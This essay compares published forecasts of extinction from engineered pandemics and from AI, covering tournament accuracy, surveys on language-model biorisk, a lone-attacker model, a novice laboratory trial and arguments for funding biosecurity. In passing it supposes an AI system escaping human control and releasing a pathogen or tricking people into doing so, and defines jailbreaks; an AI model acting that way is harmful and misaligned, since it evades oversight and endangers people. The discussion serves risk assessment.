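| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
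| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is moderate evidence in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1 if the results were unrelated, but the same rapid progress lay behind all four, so together they count for little more than a single result.

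Both groups may also have underestimated the cost of the largest AI training run. The superforecasters expected it to reach about $35 million by 2024 and the experts about $65 million, but Karger thought in 2024 that both forecasts would prove too low. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts it surveyed were still underestimating AI progress.

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' 60 times.

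The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, both in AI and in hydrogen and carbon capture. That made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture, which helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The experts' forecasts about engineered pathogens may therefore deserve more trust if biotechnology develops more like AI than like green hydrogen over the coming decades. Two fields are too few to show how often experts are right to expect faster change.

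The resolved questions also covered bioweapons, but the institute's summary mentions no surprises there and gives no separate score for biology. If these questions were mostly about rare attacks that didn't occur, both groups would have done well by giving low probabilities, and their scores would be weak evidence of which group understands the danger better.

### From 2025 to 2100

The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had expected a muddled result. When he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, he found that their median forecasts were similar on nearly all the short-run questions, so events in 2024 could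 do little to show which group was more accurate.

Even decades without an engineered pandemic would provide almost no evidence that the biorisk experts exaggerate the risk. Suppose a reader trusted the superforecasters and the experts equally in 2022. The superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, and the experts gave 1.22%. If this doesn't happen, the superforecasters will have assigned 99.75% to the actual outcome and the experts 98.78%. The reader's confidence that the superforecasters were right should then rise from 50% to 0.9975 / (0.9975 + 0.9878), or 50.2%. If there is still no such pandemic by 2050, the two groups' forecasts for that date imply that the reader's confidence should rise only to 51.7%. A single such pandemic before 2030 would leave the reader 83% confident in the experts.

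Some questions for 2030 will be more informative about AI. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, that would favour the experts by nine to one on the speed of progress. It would be weaker evidence on extinction, because superforecasters who were asked to assume such a system by 2070 still gave extinction only a 1% chance, against 6% from the AI experts. In May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their views, and most did not.

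The biological questions due in 2030 look less useful for comparing the two groups. For example, both groups predicted that about two international public health emergencies would each kill at least 10,000 people, so the result will not show which group was more accurate.

Even if one group clearly did better on short-run questions, its forecasts for 2100 might not be more accurate. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters, so nobody knows whether skill over a year or two carries over to several decades. A commenter on the XPT announcement says that some well-regarded forecasters, including the group Samotsvety, put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster does. He admits that the sample is tiny and that he may have noticed these forecasters because he agrees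 with them.

The errors on AI may still matter more directly for the pathogen figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts and superforecasters expected certain AI capabilities that raise biological risk to arrive only by 2030, but some of them arrived within months of the survey.

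## Pandemics made more likely by AI

Tables of risks usually list engineered pandemics and AI separately, but some catastrophes belong in both categories. A person might use an AI system to make a pathogen that they could not have made alone. An AI system that has escaped human control might release a pathogen itself, or get people to do it by paying or tricking them. In both cases, a disease would cause deaths that probably would not have happened without AI.

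AI may also raise the danger less directly, by speeding up biology. In his 2024 talk, Ord gave the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote his book, and DeepMind then used AlphaFold to publish the structures of 200 million. He saw no direct effect on existential risk, but thought that faster progress in biology would leave less time to prepare for new dangers. This kind of influence is hard to classify. If a laboratory accident killed a billion people in 2060, and the researchers had used AI as a routine tool, few people would call it an AI catastrophe. A sensible test is whether the disaster would have happened without AI, although a forecaster could rarely be sure.

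### Where each source counts the shared cases

Aird noted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that it is unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" includes deliberate misuse. In the 2024 talk, Ord discussed language models that teach bioterrorists under the heading of pandemics, and said they did not change the nature of the risk, because biotechnology was already spreading to less skilled people. His 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics therefore probably includes terrorists who use AI. An AI system that releases a pathogen to take power fits his 1 in 10 better. This assumes that he divided the cases the same way in 2020, when language models were much less capable.

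The XPT's questions did not separate the two risks. One pathogen question, reprinted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, covered the chance that a pathogen "will be the cause of death" for more than 1% of humanity, and the AI extinction question covered the chance that AI would cause extinction. Taken literally, both questions include a pathogen that an AI system built and released. During the debate on AI, at least one team recorded that many of its forecasters had considered a "super pathogen" developed or released by an AI system.

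The tournament's questions about bioweapon attacks, by contrast, may have missed such a case. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the organisers' definition of a "non-state actor" as any individual, group or organisation without direct official ties to a recognised government, which arguably excludes an AI system acting for itself.

The next table applies the same two cases to the main sources. Carlsmith explicitly excluded misuse. The other entries are the most natural readings of the sources' labels and questions.

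| Source | A person uses AI to cause a pandemic | An AI system releases a pathogen itself |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford poll, 2008 | Engineered pandemic | Either row, or both |
| Ord | Engineered pandemic | AI |
| Carlsmith | Not counted | AI, if the system is seeking power |
| AI Impacts, general question | AI | AI |
| AI Impacts, question on loss of control | Not counted | AI |
| XPT | Engineered pathogen, perhaps also AI | Both |

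Someone who adds Ord's pandemic figure to the AI figure from AI Impacts' general question would double-count the risk that a terrorist uses a language model to cause a pandemic. Using Carlsmith's AI figure instead would avoid this.

### What double counting does to the total and the ranking

Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the next century. In 30 of them an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe, and in 100 of them AI does. Suppose that 20 of these are the same centuries, because the pandemic would not have happened without AI. Adding the two figures gives 130 centuries, or 13%, but only 110 contain a catastrophe. The general rule is to subtract the shared cases once:

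P(pandemic or AI) = P(pandemic) + P(AI) − P(both) = 3% + 10% − 2% = 11%

Assuming that the two risks are independent would put the overlap at 3% of 10%, or 0.3%, and the total at 12.7%, but it wouldn't solve the problem.

The error in the total cannot exceed the smaller of the two figures. Ord's 10% and 3.3% add up to 13.3%, so the true total on his numbers must be between 10% and 13.3%. For the XPT's domain experts, whose medians for extinction were 3% and 1%, it would be between 3% and 4%. These ranges are small compared with the disagreements between sources.

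The ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk depends on how an analyst classifies the 20 shared centuries. Assigning them all to AI gives 100 centuries for AI and 10 for pandemics, a ratio of ten to one. Assigning them all to pandemics gives 80 and 30, a ratio of less than three to one, though the total risk is the same.

For a funder, how a catastrophe is labeled matters less than which catastrophes a measure would prevent. Vaccines and clean indoor air could help against any of the 30 pandemics, including the 20 that need AI. Controls on AI systems could help with those 20 and with the other 80 AI catastrophes. If better vaccines and air filters stopped half of the pandemics, they would prevent 15 catastrophes, about ten of which might have been counted as AI catastrophes.

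AI could also lower the danger of pandemics by helping scientists detect outbreaks and design vaccines, a possibility that XPT forecasters raised. And a pandemic that destroyed civilisation in 2050 would prevent an AI catastrophe in 2070, because nobody would be left to build the AI. None of the published pairs of figures separates these effects.

### The 2025 survey on language models and epidemics

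In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about how much AI might add to biological risk. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, a far milder event than extinction, and how that probability would change if language models (LLMs) reached certain levels of skill.

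The survey's 46 experts far outnumbered the seven specialists behind the XPT's extinction figure, and they were closer to laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, recruited staff from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Twenty-seven of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% of the group had a doctorate.

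The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The survey then asked participants to estimate the risk again, assuming separately each of 13 possible results from tests on AI systems in the first quarter of 2026. In one, an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can work out why a virology experiment has gone wrong. That assumption raised the median to 1.5%, and some of the other results raised it by about as much.

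The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. This fits the XPT, where the two groups were also much closer on large pandemics than on extinction.

The participants also gave estimates on the assumption that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. The experts' median was then 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if they also assumed two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models on their own servers and block "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to check their customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. The experts assumed that the safeguards work as described, so the 0.4% is not an estimate for partial or badly enforced rules.

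#### A benchmark that AI had already met

Most participants expected AI to match the best virologists on the test only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, which concerned long written answers to questions about biological threats.

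The survey's arithmetic partly supports treating 1.5% as the experts' real estimate now that AI has passed the test. A person's baseline has to be an average over the futures in which AI passes by early 2026 and those in which it doesn't. Somebody who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed can't have thought passing more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Their low overall estimate depended on AI being unlikely to pass, so they should have raised it a good deal on learning that it had.

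But after seeing AI pass the test years early, the same person might reasonably have concluded that the test was a poorer sign of danger than expected, rather than that AI was more dangerous. The survey can't show which conclusion the experts would have drawn, because they answered before they knew the result.

#### From one year to several decades

Using the usual conversion from annual to longer-run probabilities, the experts' medians give the following chances of at least one such epidemic.

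| Assumption | Per year | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza, no added safeguards | 1.25% | 11.8% | 27.0% | 46.7% |
| AI matches the best virologists | 1.5% | 14.0% | 31.5% | 53.0% |

The experts gave forecasts only for 2028, so the figures in the later columns are not anyone's forecasts. AI, biotechnology and defences against disease will all change a great deal over 50 years.

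These probabilities are higher than the XPT's 0.01% and 1%, but they are for a much smaller disaster. The survey's threshold is 100,000 deaths, or about one person in 80,000. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 8,000 times as many people. COVID-19 killed more than 25 million people by Ord's count, at least 250 times the survey's threshold, and he did not consider it an existential risk.

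The power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism gives a rough idea of how much less likely extinction is than an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. With one attack a year and an exponent of 0.5, attacks that kill more than 100,000 people should happen at a rate of 0.32% a year, almost exactly the experts' baseline. The match is partly luck, and the survey did not cover only terrorism. The same calculation gave only a 0.014% chance of extinction over a century. If attacks of every size were five times more frequent, the chance of extinction would rise to about 0.07%. A large rise in the annual chance of an epidemic can therefore still leave extinction very unlikely, provided AI makes attacks more frequent without making the worst ones worse.

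### GovAI's model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, reaches similar annual figures by a different method. It considers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti asks what would happen if future AI systems could act as a "lab coach", enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and as an "ops coach", helping attackers to produce plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory.

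The model has six inputs. Where two values appear in the table, the second is the one with AI's help.

| Input | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Adjustment for being caught or stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
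| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Share of attacks that become an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if that happens | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the percentages seem to be the shares who get through. That reading brings the product of the inputs closer to his published results, and it would be odd for trained biologists to be caught twice as often as beginners. On that reading, the graduates' part of the baseline is 20 million × 1% × 33%, or 66,000 capable people. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.002 attempts a year. A fifth of those become epidemics, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.04% a year. With AI's help, the same steps give about 0.87%.

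Adding the three groups gives 0.17% a year without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti's own medians are 0.15% and 1.0%. They differ from these totals because he ran simulations with a range of values for each input. His 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it.

His model estimates how many people could build a weapon and how many of them would want to, two quantities that Ord's argument about the spread of biotechnology left open. With AI's help, the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. Most of that increase comes from the assumption that an extra 10% of graduates could make a virus, so the model shows what would follow from such an AI system, not how likely one is. The figures for intent come from case studies of past attackers, comparisons with other kinds of event, and judgement. A tenfold error in them would change the result tenfold.

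Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was that AI's help would raise the chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, somewhat below Righetti's estimate. He estimated that it would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, while the reviewers' figures were 2,000 and 8,000.

Righetti's estimate of 0.15% for lone attackers is below the 0.3% that Williams and colleagues found for all human-caused epidemics, as it must be if both are right. But the two estimates are not independent, because Righetti is also an author of the survey, used data from a forecasting survey in his model, and ran the review with help from the Forecasting Research Institute.

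The model has little bearing on extinction. Its high-end estimate for a single epidemic is 10 million deaths, about one person in 800, and the model excludes attacks by states. Expected deaths rise to 50,000 a year when Righetti adds a third ability, "virus discovery", in which AI helps identify pathogens that could cause an epidemic. This ability is the most relevant to the extinction debate, because a known virus is unlikely to kill nearly everyone.

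### A laboratory trial and the developers' thresholds

Righetti defined his "lab coach" threshold by the result of a randomised trial, and he then helped run a similar study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading mid-2025 language models with safety filters switched off.

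Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with language models tended to get further through the steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

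These results suggest, but do not quite prove, that mid-2025 models fell short of Righetti's threshold. With so few successes in either group, a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. The trial's range for the core tasks extends to a 2.6-fold improvement, which would have raised 6.6% to about 17%, a gain of just over ten percentage points. The participants also had only eight weeks, and they had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which an attacker would have to obtain.

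*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could enable people with limited training to match or outperform experts on computer-based tasks. O3 matched the best virologists on a written test in April 2025, but a few months later people with access to models of the same generation mostly failed in the laboratory. This favours the second explanation for the early benchmark result, that the test was a poorer sign of danger than the experts had thought.

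AI companies run their own tests and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, OpenAI and Anthropic were using similar two-level systems in 2025. A model reaches the lower level, which resembles Righetti's "lab coach", if it can substantially help novices make or obtain dangerous weapons. It reaches the higher level, which matters more for extinction, if it can substantially help experts develop new threats, such as agents capable of causing a pandemic.

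The companies became more worried during 2025. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that OpenAI concluded in April that its models were approaching its "high" level. In May, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards and published trials in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons by a factor of about 2.5. A threshold of this kind triggers precautions, and a company can reasonably act on it before it is sure the danger is real. It doesn't estimate the probability that anybody will attack or that an attack will spread, so it can't replace any of the figures in the pandemic column.

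### Has anyone changed a probability?

Some forecasters changed their estimates because of the laboratory trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known, and 65 of them responded again afterwards. The question was about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage.

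The forecasters had expected far more of the novices to succeed, with median predictions of 12% without language models and 27% with them. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. These groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Even so, the result is worth weighing against the XPT's questions on AI benchmarks, where the experts had done better.

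After seeing the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This drop was small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters, since the middle half of their original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

The median starting estimate in this survey was 0.3%, the same as the earlier survey's baseline, even though this survey began after o3 had matched the virologists and counted a slightly broader set of outcomes. The experts had predicted that such a benchmark result would raise the risk fivefold, to 1.5%. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is loose, but there is no sign of that increase.

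A future trial could raise the estimates again. If 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without them, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%. The forecasters predicted lower success rates with AI, of 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so these predictions may well be too low.

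This evidence does not appear to have changed any of the published extinction figures. The XPT's forecasts date from before ChatGPT, and Ord gave no new numbers in his 2024 talk. If both XPT groups cut their estimates by a third, as the median forecaster in the later survey did, the biorisk experts' estimate would fall from 1% to about 0.7% and the superforecasters' from 0.01% to about 0.007%, so the experts' estimate would still be a hundred times higher.

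## The two risks compared at equal severity

Carlsmith and AI Impacts estimated only the AI risk, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated only the biological risk. Any ratio that uses one of these estimates combines figures from different people, who used different definitions. Five sources estimate both risks, and the XPT gives two pairs of estimates, one from its superforecasters and one from its domain experts.

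### The paired figures for extinction and existential catastrophe

| Source | Outcome and period | Sample and basis | Engineered pathogens | AI | AI ÷ pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford poll, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | Conference participants, number unknown; poll | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse, 100 years | Two authors, after workshops; judgement | 0.01% | 0–10% | 0 to 1,000 |
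| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | One author; judgement | 3.3% | 10% | 3 |
| Fodor, 2020 | Extinction (for AI, also permanent domination), 100 years | One author; chain of steps | 0.0002% | 0.05% | 250 |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 7 for pathogens, 29 for AI; tournament | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | At least 73 for pathogens, 88 for AI; tournament | 0.01% | 0.38% | 38 |

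The AI figure is higher wherever both figures are single numbers. Three of the ratios of AI to pandemic risk, from a conference, a philosopher and a group of specialists, lie between 2.5 and 3. The estimates are probably not independent, as Aird warned of such estimates in general, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

The high ratios are due to very low pathogen figures, not high AI figures. The superforecasters gave AI about a 1 in 260 chance of causing extinction and Fodor gave it 1 in 2,000, both far below Ord's 1 in 10. Without Pamlin and Armstrong, the highest pathogen figure in the table is about 17,000 times the lowest, while the highest AI figure is 200 times the lowest. The ratio of 38 is therefore poor evidence that AI is dangerous, because the superforecasters behind it thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction.

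Hadshar recalculated the AI medians for people who answered the final survey. Using those medians lowers both XPT ratios, to about 22 for superforecasters and 2 for experts.

Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, allows a looser comparison, because its two questions may not define the outcome in the same way. Hadshar lists the site's 1.9% forecast for AI beside the extinction forecasts, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the site's 2021 forecast of 0.17% for a biological disaster that kills more than 95% of people by 2100. These figures make the AI outcome about 11 times as likely, a ratio roughly midway between the experts' and the superforecasters' ratios in proportional terms.

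These numbers are worth checking against the originals, because at least two secondary lists contain errors. Hadshar's table gives Fodor's AI estimate as 0.0005%, which is a hundred times too low, since the probabilities of his steps multiply to 0.05%. Aird's database has the right figure for Fodor but gives Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, when the figure in their report is 0.01%. Using Hadshar's figure, Fodor's ratio would be 2.5 instead of 250, and he would seem to agree with the Oxford participants.

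### Disasters short of extinction

| Deaths | Source | Engineered pathogens | AI | AI ÷ pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | Oxford poll | 30% | 10% | 0.33 |
| At least 1 billion | Oxford poll | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| More than 10% of humanity | XPT superforecasters | 0.8% | 2.13% | 2.7 |
| More than 10% of humanity | XPT domain experts | 3% | 12% | 4 |

A billion people were about 15% of humanity in 2008, so the poll's threshold of a billion deaths is similar to the XPT's threshold of 10%. The Oxford participants thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as AI to cause a disaster of that size. Fourteen years later, both groups in the XPT thought AI was about three or four times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause one.

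For smaller disasters, the XPT has forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, but no matching forecasts for AI. The chance that AI kills 1% can't be lower than the chance that it kills 10%, however, which the domain experts put at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.13%. The experts' AI figure for 1% must therefore be above their 10.25% for engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' pathogen figure is 4%, so they may have considered pathogens the more likely cause at that level. On the experts' figures, engineered pathogens could be more likely than AI only for disasters that kill fewer than about 80 million people.

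### Why the order changed after 2008

Progress in AI does not fully explain the change. In 2008 no program could hold a sensible conversation, and by 2022 language models were writing fluent prose. That progress alone should have raised the AI figures and left the pathogen figures about where they were. The AI figure rose from 5% in the poll to 12% among the experts, but fell to about 2% among the superforecasters. The pathogen figure fell from 10% to 3% among the experts and to 0.8% among the superforecasters.

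The experts' ratio is eight times the poll's. Their higher AI figure accounts for a factor of 2.4 and their lower pathogen figure for a factor of 3.3, so AI progress can explain less than half of the change. It explains none of the change for the superforecasters, whose ratio rose entirely because their pathogen figures were lower. Perhaps people had become more confident in medicine after the COVID-19 vaccines, but respondents were not asked to give reasons for their pathogen figures, so there is no way to tell.

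Different samples probably account for more of the difference. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and the poll drew on very different people, and even within the tournament the estimates depended heavily on who was asked. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that, on the question about 1% of humanity, the median biorisk expert gave a higher probability than about 90% of the superforecasters did. The median superforecaster would have ranked between the 14th and 21st percentiles of the experts. At least two experts put the chance above 25%, while about a tenth of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

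The ratio can change greatly when the two figures come from different groups. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, comparing the biorisk experts' pathogen figure (3%) with the superforecasters' AI figure (2.13%) would put pathogens first, as in 2008. Comparing the superforecasters' pathogen figure (0.8%) with the AI experts' AI figure (12%) would put AI ahead by a factor of 15. The domain experts' ratio of 4 also combines figures from two groups, but the superforecasters answered both questions and still put AI first, so mixing groups can't be the only reason for the reversal.

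AI's lead can also disappear when fewer experts are counted. Hadshar reports separate AI medians for the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. The five AI experts in that group gave a median of 3% for the death of a tenth of humanity, the same as the biorisk experts' median for pathogens. Their median for extinction was 0.24%, about a quarter of the biorisk experts' 1%. The comparison is unfair because good predictors of others' views gave lower figures for every danger, and nobody has published their medians for pathogens. Still, it shows that the ranking of the two risks can depend on the answers of a handful of people.

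The wording also changed, but the changes we can trace should have made the reversal less likely. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about the single biggest engineered pandemic but about all deaths from AI, which if anything made the 2008 pathogen figure too low. The XPT required the deaths to fall within five years, which probably excludes more AI disasters than pandemics, since a pandemic usually kills quickly and an AI takeover might take decades. The remaining explanation is the setting, because XPT participants debated AI for months but answered the pathogen question without discussion. Their AI forecasts may also include deaths from pathogens that an AI system releases.

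The most plausible explanation is that the XPT recruited people who thought large engineered pandemics less likely than the Oxford participants did, and that progress in AI raised the specialists' estimates of AI risk. Testing this properly would require asking the same people the same questions at two dates, which nobody has done.

### The case for putting engineered pandemics first

Most published figures make AI the larger risk of extinction, but the larger risk isn't necessarily the better one to spend money on. Biosecurity specialists have offered several reasons to favour pandemics, which fit together like this:

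1. Pandemics have killed large shares of humanity before, and AI has not.
2. A pandemic can do enormous harm without ending humanity, and preventing that harm is worth a lot.
3. There are cheap, well-understood defences against pandemics, while researchers still disagree about how to make very capable AI safe.
4. Very few people work on the worst pandemics.
5. Extra money therefore does more good against pandemics, even if AI is more dangerous.

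Most of the material comes from two specialists. Gregory Lewis, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* in 2020. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 calculations, was running Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme when he explained in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours why he works on biology instead of AI. Neither claims that everyone should put pandemics first, and Lewis calls each of his own sources of evidence equivocal.

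#### Precedents

Lewis lists four events that came close to a global biological catastrophe. The Plague of Justinian killed perhaps 3% of the world's people in the sixth century, the Black Death about 10%, and the 1918 influenza between 2.5% and 5%. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas contributed to the loss of about 80% of Mexico's native population. AI has caused nothing comparable, so a sceptical funder can at least be sure that pandemics are a real danger.

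Lewis also explains why none of the four quite qualifies. The two plagues and the American epidemics left a large part of humanity untouched. The 1918 influenza reached almost everywhere but killed a smaller share and had a limited effect on history. The Plague of Justinian may not belong on the list, since a 2019 review of papyri, inscriptions and pollen found little sign of a great disaster. One modelling study suggests that if the 1918 virus spread today, it would kill only a tenth as large a share of the people it infected. Because all four diseases were natural, they are good evidence that a pandemic can kill a tenth of humanity, but not that an engineered one could kill everybody.

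The Soviet programme is the closest precedent for engineered weapons. Snyder-Beattie accepts that a contagious weapon makes little strategic sense, but points out that the Soviet Union spent a great deal on smallpox anyway. He thinks such programmes acquire bureaucratic interests that have little to do with strategy. This weakens the argument from motive, but does not show that any state would release such a weapon.

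#### Harm short of extinction

Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of a roughly 50% chance that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 will occur within 25 years. That figure includes natural outbreaks. Measures against the worst pandemics would often help with these milder ones too. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* gives the examples of disease surveillance, which can detect small outbreaks as well as large ones, and better protective equipment, which works against any airborne infection.

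Some of this work may pay for itself. Lewis cites a World Bank estimate that investing $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion in joint programmes for human and animal health would make pandemics 20% less likely, with an economic return of 14% to 49%. He considers the estimate optimistic, but thinks the return would probably still be good after correcting for that. A donor who doubts every extinction estimate could fund such a programme for its economic return alone.

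How much this counts depends on the donor's values. Lewis writes mainly out of concern for humanity's long-term future, and he guesses that a biological disaster begins to threaten civilisation only when it kills about 10% of people. He doesn't count antibiotic resistance as such a threat, although it kills 100 million people over 35 years in a worst-case model. A donor who shares his outlook would give little weight to the milder pandemics that make this part of the case strong for other donors.

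#### Remedies

Snyder-Beattie's plan has four parts: protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and vaccines and drugs. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until the medicines are ready. His team believes the plan could cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half.

Much of the equipment is simple. An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber-like mask that filters out about 99% of particles, and Snyder-Beattie says it lasts 20 years in storage. If two people each wear one without an exhalation valve, exposure between them falls by a factor of about 10,000, which he thinks would stop even measles. 80,000 Hours puts the price below $50 a mask. It also cites modelling by the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, which estimates that enough respirators for essential workers everywhere would cost about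 $50 billion over 20 years.

His underlying argument is more about physics than medicine. An attacker may spend thousands of times less than a defender who has to buy a vaccine for a whole country. But walls and good filters stop a germ however it was engineered, and heat, ultraviolet light and common chemicals destroy it. He therefore thinks a defender who is willing to pay can protect most people, which was never true of nuclear weapons.

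The case for AI remedies is less settled. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety as a field with competing schools of thought and few points of general agreement, but says it knows of several biosecurity measures that are very likely to reduce catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, likewise writes in its guide to biological risks that philanthropists can fund "clear and tractable interventions". Sandberg and Bostrom found a similar contrast years earlier, when they asked the Oxford participants what they would recommend to policymakers. Participants showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, but their views on emerging technologies such as AI were mixed. Some wanted governments to avoid funding these technologies, and others wanted crash programmes to develop them safely before anyone else did.

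The evidence that these remedies would prevent extinction is weaker than the evidence that they filter air. "At least half" is the planners' own estimate, and nobody has tested the plan in a disaster that threatened food and power supplies. Snyder-Beattie also suggests that about $50 million could end pandemics in Norway. That is only about $9 per inhabitant, so most Norwegians would go without a mask unless masks cost far less than $50 each in bulk.

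Snyder-Beattie's most striking example of prevention is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life and which immune systems might fail to recognise. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards them, published a warning against making them. Snyder-Beattie had put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1% to 2%, and thinks the near-consensus against them has reduced it by a factor of two to four, to perhaps 0.25%. The 0.25% figure assumes both the lowest starting point and the largest reduction, and the estimates before and after are both his own guesses. If he is even roughly right, persuading scientists not to make mirror bacteria removed at least half a percentage point of extinction risk, equal to a twentieth of Ord's AI risk.

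#### Neglect

Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% within our lifetimes. He says even someone who gives AI a 30% chance of causing extinction could reasonably work on biological risk, because the work is so tractable and neglected. The 30% is an illustration, not his own forecast. He believes fewer than 100 people work full time on strategies that would cover the worst biological scenarios.

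He also doubts that biological risk is more than ten times less important than AI risk. This fits his own numbers only at the top of his range for biological risk, since his 30% for AI is ten times 3% but thirty times 1%. His 1% to 3% is also about 40 to 110 times the highest total he and Millett calculated in 2017, which they said left out future technology.

### Replies from those who put AI first

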